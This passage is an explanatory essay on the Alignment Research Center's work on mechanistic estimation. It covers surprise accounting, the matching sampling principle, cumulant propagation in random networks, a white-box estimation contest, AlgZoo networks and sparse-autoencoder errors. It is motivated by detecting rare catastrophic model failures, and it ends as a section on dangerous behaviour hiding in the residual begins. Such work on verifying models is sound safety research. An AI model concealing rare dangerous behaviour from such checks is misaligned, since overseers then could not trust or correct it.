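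Nobody designs a trained network this way, so the amount of optimisation is harder to know. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, describes a collection of tiny trained networks. The smallest one that ARC works through has ten weights. Its task is to pick the smaller of two numbers, and it fails about once in 13,000 tries. The network divides the inputs into six regions. In each, it computes a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive, and answers according to the sign.

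ARC's explanation uses 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the rough sizes of four of them. It uses another 4 bits to specify which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four of the regions. In each of the other two regions, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, which takes 11 bits. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over.

ARC says that this "plausibly matches" the optimisation, since training probably had to make those pairs nearly equal. That is reasonable, but it infers the amount of optimisation from the explanation being tested. The only independent figure is an upper limit, since training can't have applied more bits of optimisation than the weights contain. Ten weights stored as 32-bit numbers contain 320 bits, eight times the total. The limit can show that an explanation is too long, but not that it is complete. ARC wouldn't accept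 a region-by-region account of a much deeper network because it would be too long, as the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

Cryptography causes a further problem, as Vaintrob notes in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*. If finding the reason for a behaviour requires a secret key, the test may correctly show that something is missing, but researchers will have no practical way to find it.

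### Objections to the score

A reader of Hilton's post asked why the OR gate counts for only one bit. Hilton replied that the figure depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of reference class, the set of circuits from which this one is assumed to be drawn at random. In the example's reference class, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. Hilton conceded that this arbitrariness is an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise, and that ARC hadn't resolved it.

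Large structures remain worth including when the reference class changes, but the choice of class can decide whether structures near the break-even point, which are common in the long tail, belong in the explanation. If the reference class included all 16 possible two-input gates, naming the OR gate would take four bits instead of one, and so would matching each of the seven pairs of gates. The full explanation would then need 47 bits instead of 23, which is still far fewer than 256. But the NOT pattern by itself would save nothing, because partner gates drawn from all 16 types don't preserve any correlation on average. Adding it would raise the total by 15 bits, whereas with the original class it lowered the total slightly.

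For a trained network, one natural choice is the same network with random weights. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, suggest that an estimator with no arguments should treat a network as if its weights were random. But they ran into a similar problem when they tried to require an estimator's errors to average zero over some distribution of problems. They call the choice of distribution "seemingly arbitrary" and would rather do without one. Hilton also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or use subjective ones that match no exact probability distribution, which would make the bit counts even harder to determine.

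Another reader thought the method sounded like minimum description length, an established way of choosing between models. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) defines the aim as minimising |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the hypothesis in bits and |D:H| is the length of the data given the hypothesis. Hilton agreed that the basic idea is the same but said the task is different. If the data are the circuit's 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, minimum description length would choose a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit fits the data perfectly but explains nothing about the one Hilton built. A heuristic explanation has to show why Hilton's particular circuit, with all its gates, behaves as it does.

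The distinction holds, but both methods need to count all the information involved. *A Minimum Description Length Approach* notes that a network could in principle hide an entire body of text in a single weight, so counting weights isn't enough. An explanation can similarly hide information in the estimator that reads it. An estimator with a built-in rule for Hilton's circuit could give the right answer from a one-bit explanation. In Wu's study of the network that finds the largest of several numbers, the estimator and the explanation were hard to separate, and Wu treated them as a single object.

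A good score also doesn't rule out a misleading choice of facts. Suppose a quantity is the sum of many terms, and an argument consists of computing all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. Surprise accounting adds to the total for each computation, so a search for low totals would favour a short argument about the whole sum. But Christiano and colleagues accept that an estimator given the one-sided argument could still give a misleading estimate.

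Everyone knew from the start that the circuit always outputs TRUE. A reader asked what to do when a claim, such as "this model never does anything dangerous", is only a hope. Hilton suggested explaining what sampling can establish, then seeing what else the explanation implies. If someone knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the surprise with no explanation would still be about 241 bits. The 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it shows that the circuit outputs TRUE on the remaining inputs too.

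All this assumes that someone has an explanation to score. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objected that surprise accounting measures explanations of systems people can already interpret, and that it was unclear how it would help them understand new ones. In 2024, ARC planned to write a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, while the network itself was training. Adjusting many parameters at once might help with structures that save bits only in combination, but the plan was only an outline.

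ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but now focuses on a target it considers easier. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, describes this target as estimating a model's loss by deduction, without running samples, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of compute.

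## How well the independence assumption works in random networks

Sampling is hard to beat because it requires no understanding of the network. Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs typically estimates the mean output with a squared error of about V/N, where V is the variance of the output across inputs. Reducing the squared error to ε²V, for some tolerance ε, takes N = 1/ε² runs. A tolerance of 0.01 takes 10,000 runs and gives an estimate that is typically off by 1% of the output's standard deviation.

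### The matching sampling principle

In November 2025, the Alignment Research Center conjectured that reasoning from a network's weights can always do at least this well for the same computing cost. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The principle involves an architecture M with weights θ, and an estimator G that reads the weights together with an explanation of them, π, also known as advice. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has some advice at most a constant factor longer than the weights, that together meet three conditions for every ε:

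1. G takes no longer than running the network 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]
3. G is mechanistic.

The inequality means that the estimator's squared error is no larger than a sampler's. The network takes two inputs, x and a context c. G has to average over x, and c determines which average. Without c, the advice could contain the answer and G could copy it. Since c is random and the advice can't depend on it, the advice has to be useful for many different averages.

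"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from how the network works, while sampling relies on unseen inputs behaving like the ones already seen. If someone tries 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 every time, those results alone don't change a mechanistic estimate for the other inputs. ARC believes that if the network does always output 1, a short explanation for this exists, but someone has to supply it.

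ARC hoped to find a formal substitute for this loose definition. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin. If it had been true, researchers could have searched for estimators that achieve the margin, a purely formal property that is much easier for AI systems to work with. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, so the stronger conjecture is very likely false. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which remains unproven. Achieving the margin also wouldn't have shown that an estimator is mechanistic, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often achieve it just by running the network on inputs spread more evenly than random ones.

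ARC adopted the principle because it previously had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. It also expects that an estimator that could match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so a sampler would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knew the three conditions and that they were independent could estimate each one separately, using about three million runs in total.

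### Passing a distribution through the layers

Networks with random weights are the simplest place to test the principle. They are untrained, so they have no learned structure to supply as advice, and the estimator has to rely on its default assumptions.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is about estimating the average output of a particular random multilayer perceptron (MLP) over all inputs, when all its weights are known. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights, where n is the width, then applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

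The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It summarises the distribution of the activations at one layer and works out the corresponding summary for the next. The summary consists of cumulants. The first cumulant κ(X) is the mean, and the second, κ(X, Y), is the covariance, or the variance if X and Y are the same. They are related by

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

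so presuming independence means setting the last term to zero. The third cumulant, κ(X, Y, Z), measures dependence among three variables beyond what their means and covariances account for, and higher orders continue the pattern. In a joint normal distribution, every cumulant above the second is zero. Cumulant propagation keeps cumulants up to some order K and, with one exception described below, presumes that the rest are zero.

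With K = 2, the calculation starts from the inputs, which have means of zero, variances of one and no covariance. It carries means and covariances through the weights exactly, since multiplying activations with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ by the weight matrix W gives a mean of Wμ and a covariance of WΣWᵀ.

The method's approximation enters at the ReLU step. The method treats each neuron's value as normal, with the mean and variance it has just computed, and works out what ReLU does to it. If a normal variable has mean zero and standard deviation σ, its ReLU has a mean of about 0.40σ and a variance of about 0.34σ². For the covariance of two different neurons, the method multiplies the old covariance by each neuron's probability of being positive. If both means are zero, this leaves a quarter of the covariance. The exact formula has further terms, which the method drops, but they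 are small. In the first layer of a network of width 256, two neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√256, or 0.06, which makes the next term 2% of the one the method keeps.

These two steps repeat until the last layer, where the mean is the estimate. With larger values of K, the method works the same way but tracks more cumulants. The network never runs on an actual input.

### Billions of small dependencies

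The number of cumulants grows very quickly with their order, as the table shows for one layer of width 256. Many entries are duplicates, because κ(X, Y) = κ(Y, X), so the table also gives the number of distinct entries. The last column gives the rough size of an entry that involves different neurons, ignoring constant factors.

| Order | Entries | Distinct entries | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
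| 2 | 65,536 | 32,896 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 16.8 million | 2.8 million | 0.004 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 183 million | 0.0002 |

An MLP of this width with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, so a single layer has more than 500 distinct fourth-order cumulants for every weight in the whole network. These cumulants are a long tail of small contributions, and their small size alone doesn't justify ignoring them. Each entry is about 16 times smaller than at the previous order, but there are 256 times as many entries, so if their contributions all had the same sign, the higher orders would matter more than the lower ones.

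These entries are negligible because their contributions mostly cancel. The third cumulant of a neuron in the next layer is the sum of all 16.8 million entries, each multiplied by three weights. Ignoring constant factors, a weight is about 1/16, so each product is about 0.004 × (1/16)³, or one millionth. If all the products had the same sign, the total would be about 16. Because the weights have random signs, the total is instead about one millionth times the square root of 16.8 million, which is 0.004. The same cancellation happens at every layer. This follows from the central limit theorem, since a sum of many nearly independent terms is close to normal, and a normal distribution's cumulants above the second are zero.

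So effects without structure do largely cancel in random networks, although this premise earlier seemed to have the smallest margin for error. The correlations of 0.06 here are larger than the 0.01 correlations that caused so much error in the earlier example, but the earlier ones all had the same sign, so they added up instead of cancelling. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, keeping cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of at most order 1/nᴷ. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments with ReLU show the same scaling once the network is wide enough.

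The exception is cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as κ(X, X, Y, Y). These are too large to drop with the others of the same order. At order four they are typically about 0.004, some 16 times the size of the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore compute quantities with repeated neurons separately, and when K is odd they also keep one number that sums up the paired cumulants of the next order. With K = 1, for instance, the method tracks the total variance as well as the means. When they removed these two corrections as a test, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. They had to analyze the errors mathematically to find out which small quantities mattered, and could then replace a great many of them with a single number.

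### Cost and accuracy

For a network of width n, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs involves n × n matrices. The basic version of cumulant propagation takes time of the same order. A better version compresses the largest table of cumulants by factorising it, without changing the answer. When ε² is at most of order 1/n², this version takes time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n.

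Since constant factors could cancel this advantage at realistic sizes, Wu and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks, comparing its estimates with averages over about 17 billion (2³⁴) samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the advantage was around 10 to 100 across most of the range, and in some cases the method matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

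ARC has found similar methods for a few other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers three of them: the fraction of space that satisfies a set of random linear inequalities, the number of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity related to the determinant. Like the random MLPs, these problems contain nothing learned, so they test the default assumptions but not the use of advice.

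### Estimating rare events

ARC is mainly interested in failures too rare to show up in samples. Under its plan, developers would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from what the model has learned, then train the model to reduce that probability, even if nobody had ever seen the failure.

To test this on random networks, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold layer. They used K = 3, which took about as many operations as running 5,695 samples.

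A sampler with that budget can't accurately estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about two in a million. About 99% of the time it draws no such event and estimates zero. Otherwise it usually draws one, and its estimate is 100 times too high. Its root-mean-square error is about ten times the true probability, while cumulant propagation's was less than 30% of the true probability. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all the alternatives down to probabilities almost 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

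The third cumulant was important to this result. An alternative that estimated the mean and variance of each input to the threshold from samples, then assumed a normal distribution, did worse because rare events depend on how the tails differ from normal. Estimating the third cumulant from samples as well helped, but calculating it from the weights was more accurate. Dropping small dependencies is therefore riskier for rare events than for averages, and the number of cumulant orders needed depends on how rare the event is.

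The test also used a favourable kind of event. A neuron in a random network crosses a high threshold when many ordinary contributions happen to add up. A trained network could also contain a specific mechanism that fires on a few inputs, and we couldn't detect it from the tail of a nearly normal distribution.

### Deeper networks

Cumulant propagation gets less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, as a fraction of V, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the error by 8 when K = 3 and by 16 when K = 4. A sampler's error doesn't grow with depth, and with eight hidden layers at width 256, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling at K = 4. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

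The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton concedes that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice. The code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently, and it repeats work that the operation counts leave out. Wu and colleagues expect better engineering to fix this. Depth is a harder problem, and nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random MLPs when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when the width stays fixed and the tolerance keeps shrinking.

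### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better methods in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Contestants had to write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The program had a fixed budget of operations, enough to run the network about 65,000 times. Its score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, or by a set minimum share if it used less than that. Lower scores were better. AIcrowd, the platform that ran the contest with ARC, allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote that it was strongly confident that the best possible algorithms for the problem avoid sampling entirely.

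AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256 and the depth at 32 layers, four times the depth in the warm-up round. Sampling did well on these networks. skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) describes an entry that runs every network on the same fixed, carefully spread set of inputs. It scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than the 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reports a score of 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ for a method closer to ARC's, worse than ordinary sampling.

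Other entries may have done better with methods that nobody described. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, cites a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented. But the organisers' own account, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), also reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

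For Phase 2, the organisers increased the networks' width to 1,024 and reduced their depth to 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as for the four-layer networks in Wu and colleagues' experiments. If their conjecture about depth is right, the error at K = 3 should fall by a factor of about 500.

In September 2026, *Everything we tried*, by the solo contestant 504aldo, described a sampling-free entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard. Its score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ was more than 200 times better than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling. The entry tracks third-order cumulants, using code that Anthropic's Claude wrote under the contestant's direction. Wu and colleagues' original algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so most of the work went into finding which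 parts of it could be left out.

Some of these attempts are directly relevant to the long tail. At width 1,024, a layer has about a billion third-order cumulants, but the next ReLU step uses only about a million of them, those in which a neuron appears at least twice. When 504aldo discarded the others from the contributions of earlier layers, the error became 45 times larger, because later layers mix the discarded cumulants back into the ones that matter. The fourth-order cumulants were easier to handle. Part of their effect closely followed the covariances, and including it through one fitted number per layer roughly halved the error. Both groups were far too numerous to examine one by one, and 504aldo had to test them to find out which had a short summary.

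*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early Phase 2 entry that combined covariance propagation and sampling by taking a weighted average of their estimates. It scored about 25% better than its baseline, but its score of 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ was more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's. When 504aldo tried using samples to correct the third-order method, the gains were too small to justify the extra computation, because nothing that could be computed quickly was correlated with the remaining error.

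The leading entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less compute, but 504aldo didn't know what methods they used. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The prizes for best score depend on a final run on networks that the contestants haven't seen, so the public leaderboard doesn't determine the winners. Public information doesn't yet show whether the winning entry avoided sampling.

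## Whether the residual looks like noise in trained networks

Small effects cancel in a random network because its weights have independent signs. The signs may not stay independent during training, because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss. The effects of weights that serve the same function can then add up instead of cancelling, so an estimate that works for a random network may fail after training.

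Noise was a decent approximation for the leftover matrices in Gross and colleagues' small trained transformers, discussed earlier, but those networks have one layer and were trained on a task with a very simple solution.

### How training lines up small effects

Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden neurons and adds up their outputs using second-layer weights of size 0.01. Each neuron's output contains a faint trace of some pattern g in the input. The traces have size 0.01, and half are positive and half negative. If the second-layer weights have random signs, the traces mostly cancel, and g appears in the output with a strength of about

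0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01

Now suppose someone trains the second layer to output g. The first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of g times that neuron's output, which is the neuron's trace. Neurons with positive traces get more positive weights and neurons with negative traces get more negative ones. Once the signs match, weights of the same size as before give g a strength of

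0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1

The pattern is now 100 times stronger, although no neuron has changed and no weight needs to be larger.

Cumulant propagation could miss this, depending on the pattern. Let g be the product x₁x₂x₃ of three independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance one. Then g is uncorrelated with each input and with the product of any two of them. The lowest-order nonzero cumulant linking g to the inputs is the fourth-order κ(x₁, x₂, x₃, g) = 1. A method that keeps only cumulants up to order three would estimate the average of x₁x₂x₃g as 0, but the true average is 1.

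The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects problems of this kind, because specific high-order dependencies can matter much more after training. ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. It doesn't yet have the inductive step, which would be an algorithm that updates the estimator's advice after every training step with the new dependencies to track.

The advice could describe a more structured distribution, from which the trained weights look like a random draw. In the example above, each second-layer weight would take the sign of its neuron's trace and otherwise be random. ARC doubts that this works quite as stated. A network could begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The structure that matters might then be in the function's output, and a short description of the weights wouldn't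 reveal it.

In one simple setting, Wu and colleagues used their estimator to train a student network to imitate a random teacher network of a different width. The student followed the gradient of an estimated loss instead of a sampled one. This method worked, though no better than ordinary training. But a random teacher has no learned structure, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that learn a structured task.

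### Training only the second layer

ARC's most developed work on learned weights concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer stays random and gradient descent trains the second. The estimator has to match sampling for every possible second layer, on average over random first layers.

If the second layer can be anything, it is unsafe to drop the small residual from each neuron. For a single ReLU neuron with a standard normal input, a linear term and a squared term together account for about 97% of the variance in the output. But the second layer adds up thousands of neurons with positive and negative weights, and training can set these weights so that the 97% cancels across neurons, leaving an output built entirely from the remaining 3%. The largest cumulants may therefore not be the low-order ones, which is why the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant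 propagation to work here.

ARC instead rewrites the whole network, up to its final activation function, as a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients form a list for single inputs, a table for pairs, a three-dimensional table for triples, and so on. With n₀ inputs, the table for groups of d inputs has n₀ᵈ entries. Each entry sums contributions from all the neurons with their trained weights, so the tables already include the effects of training. ARC found that all the tables it needs fit in the advice, provided that the competing sampler gets fewer runs than there are hidden neurons. It also believes an algorithm could learn the tables while the network trains.

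The harder part is using them. Each cumulant of the polynomial is a sum of infinitely many terms, and each term multiplies copies of the tables together and adds up the matching entries. The variance is the simplest case. With suitable scaling, it is

Var = Σ d! × (sum of the squared entries in table d)

where d runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every term is positive or zero, so the terms that an estimator leaves out can't cancel, and stopping early can only make the variance too low. For higher cumulants the terms can have either sign, but there are many more ways to combine the tables.

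When the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, ARC can approximate the sum by brute force within the time allowed. At less extreme widths, ARC needs to know which terms it can drop. It plans to use each table's operator norm, which measures how much the table can stretch a vector. A term can contribute substantially only if every table in it has a large norm, so ARC can stop calculating a term once it finds a table with a small norm.

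This is more cautious than presuming a term is zero until someone objects, because the estimator drops a term only after checking that it is small. But there are infinitely many terms, so they also have to shrink faster than their number grows, or the long tail will still add up to something large. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this step but no full solution.

There has been less progress on the wider problem of turning learned structure into advice. Winer wrote in the 2026 overview for ARC that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He thinks finding good examples in simple models would be a major success, and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

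### Three networks from AlgZoo

AlgZoo lets researchers test these ideas on networks in which training has shaped every weight. The collection has four families of networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. If h is the list of hidden activations and x is the next number, the update is

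new h = ReLU(Ah + bx)

where A is a matrix of weights and b is a list of weights. After the last number, a final matrix turns h into one score per position, and the highest score is the network's answer. The numbers in the list are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows how far the Alignment Research Center got with three of these networks. The fourth column gives the accuracy of a network that the researchers built by hand, using what they had learned from the trained one.

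| Parameters | Numbers in list | Accuracy | Hand-built accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No competitive estimate |

The 10-parameter network is the one whose explanation came to about 40 bits in the discussion of surprise accounting. Its mechanism is easy to see in the hand-built version. After the first number, x₀, one hidden neuron holds x₀ if x₀ is positive, and the other holds −x₀ if x₀ is negative. After the second number, x₁, one holds x₁ − x₀ if x₁ is larger, and the other holds x₀ − x₁ if x₀ is larger. The active neuron therefore identifies the smaller number.

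The trained network's weights have the same signs, but its subtraction is slightly off because coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. From this mismatch, ARC predicted an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas a sampler would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The residual here is a tiny mismatch with a known effect, so none of it has to be treated as noise.

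The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons and takes three steps. Each neuron can be on or off at each step, so there are up to 4,096 possible patterns. A computer could check them all, but ARC wouldn't count that as an adequate explanation. Its researchers used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of calculations. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of compute. To measure the errors fairly, they added noise to the weights many times and compared the estimates with the true accuracy of each noisy copy. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure of this than they are for the smaller one.

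### Why the 432-parameter network resisted

With 16 neurons and ten steps, the largest of the three networks has far too many on-off patterns to check. ARC instead looked for neurons whose function it could recognise, and found a pair that tracks the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. The two values therefore always add up to the largest number so far. If the list begins 3, 5, 2, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0).

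Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, except that each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. This makes features like these useful for the task. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima, but it needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16.

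The analysis stalled for three reasons. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so the researchers couldn't separate them into small groups. They also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The third reason, and the most relevant to the long tail, is approximation error. The descriptions of the five neurons treat many small weights as zero and other weights as exactly 1 or −1. The resulting errors grow as neurons build on other neurons, and ARC had no way to account for them.

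Sampling is hard to match even for a network this small. Running the network on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications and typically estimates its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. To match this, an explanation would have to predict the combined effect of all the approximations about as precisely, using about the same amount of computation. ARC says that doing this for most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough.

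One reader who responded to ARC's request looked at four neurons and found that the signal reaching each one at the next step was close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance overall, but only about 95% on some subsets of the inputs. The formula explained little about how the network's weights produce this pattern, and the reader hadn't studied most of the other neurons.

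Keane found that setting every number in the list to zero except the largest two raised the network's accuracy from 95.3% to 100%, so its mistakes come from the other eight numbers, which it should have ignored. An explanation of the main mechanism alone would predict 100% accuracy, and the residual accounts for the entire 4.7-point gap.

Those eight numbers may not act like noise. They are independent of one another before sorting, but their effects on the output may not be, because they all pass through the same 16 neurons and the largest numbers help determine which of those neurons are on. Keane also found that disabling almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, so there was no set of unimportant neurons to discard.

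Keane then tried to simplify the calculation. After a large number arrives, the sequence of neurons that are on is fairly stable, so Keane could combine the remaining steps into a single matrix. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, three directions in that matrix account for 94 to 98% of the variation in the scores. In the opposite order, one direction accounts for 87 to 93%. Hilton thought an earlier version of the argument was getting close, and asked Keane to turn it into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

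That hasn't happened. In a later comment, Hilton called six months of progress on the networks "fairly marginal" and wrote that researchers were not much closer to meeting the challenge, though he excluded ARC's more general research from this judgement. ARC also hasn't run a public contest on trained networks. Hilton explained that contestants could spend a lot of compute in advance fitting a formula that predicts a network's output from its weights, which would be hard to beat with mechanistic methods.

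A network with 432 parameters is easy to train but has so far been much harder to explain. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, describes the organisation's riskier bet as the hope that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and puts the chance of this at less than 50-50.

### Reconstruction errors in language models

Language models are too large for this kind of analysis, so researchers have tested their residuals indirectly. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For comparison, Gurnee moved the activations the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random move, depending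 on the layer.

The errors are therefore not noise that points equally in all directions. But such noise is a weak baseline, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random push mostly goes in directions the model hardly uses. Later that year, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using random changes that better reflect how real activations vary, and the reconstruction errors were no longer unusually damaging. This suits ARC's approach fairly well, because an estimator could record the covariance of the errors and assume no further structure, although the errors may still have structure that this test doesn't detect.

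In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, also from 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found more structure in the error. A linear formula applied to the original activations predicted about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. The formula would have failed if the error were noise unrelated to the activations. Larger autoencoders also mostly had large errors on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

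Engels and colleagues found signs that the predictable part of an autoencoder's error contains features that the autoencoder hasn't learned. Predictability alone wouldn't show this. If an autoencoder always returned 90% of the correct activation, a linear formula would predict the error perfectly, and one sentence would explain it. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, which makes it the better candidate for noise. It still caused its proportional share of the rise in loss, so an explanation has to account for its size.

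In the 2025 paper *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Nikita Koriagin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the errors that an existing one made on specialised text. Adding the two outputs together explained more of the variance and brought the language model's loss closer to its original value. Some of the error on that text was therefore structure that the first autoencoder had missed, probably because its training data contained too little text of that kind.

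These studies concern the errors of particular dictionaries, so they don't directly measure what a better explanation would leave out. But they show that failing to find structure with one tool is weak evidence that there is none.

### Small weights with no function

Some of the residual seems to be a by-product of superposition. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines this part. Superposition makes the features' directions overlap, so some weights between features do nothing useful and exist only because of the overlap. Ameisen and colleagues faced the same problem in language models, where two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them.

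For many unrelated features, noise is a natural model of this interference. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.032. If 50 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about 0.032 × √50, or 0.2. If all the overlaps had the same sign, it would be about 1.6, which is larger than the feature's own signal at full strength. Real interference may be lower than the random estimate, because separating features that often appear together can reduce the training loss.

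But a weight can have no function and still be far from random. Suppose a network has to pass two features, x₁ and x₂, through a single neuron and recover both. It can store h = x₁ − x₂ and output ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the outputs are correctly 1 and 0. The connection from x₁ to the second output has a weight of −1, as large as the useful connection, but it does no harm because ReLU turns the negative value into zero. Anthropic researchers found features stored in opposite pairs like this in small trained networks in 2022.

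The arrangement fails when both features equal 1, because h is then 0 and so are both outputs. If each feature independently appears on one input in a thousand, this happens on one input in a million, so it adds little to the training loss. On ordinary inputs the extra connection makes no difference, and a researcher could reasonably leave it out. But if the two features always appeared together, the same connection would make both outputs 0 every time they appeared.

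The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to whether it is noise. A weight of −1 can be harmless, and thousands of traces of size 0.01 can together produce the whole output. On the present evidence, noise is a reasonable model for overlaps between many unrelated features and a rough one for the leftover matrices in very simple trained networks. It also works for some average effects of autoencoder errors, if the estimate includes their covariance. It works badly where training favors coordinated small effects, or where a dictionary has missed features that the network uses. For the 432-parameter network, nobody has yet found a noise model that predicts how often the eight smaller numbers lead to a wrong answer.

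## Whether dangerous behaviour can hide in the residual

An explanation can predict a network's average behaviour well and still miss something the network does on one input in a billion. If that rare behaviour could be catastrophic, the explanation's average accuracy gives little assurance of safety.

### Why rare behaviour is cheap to leave out

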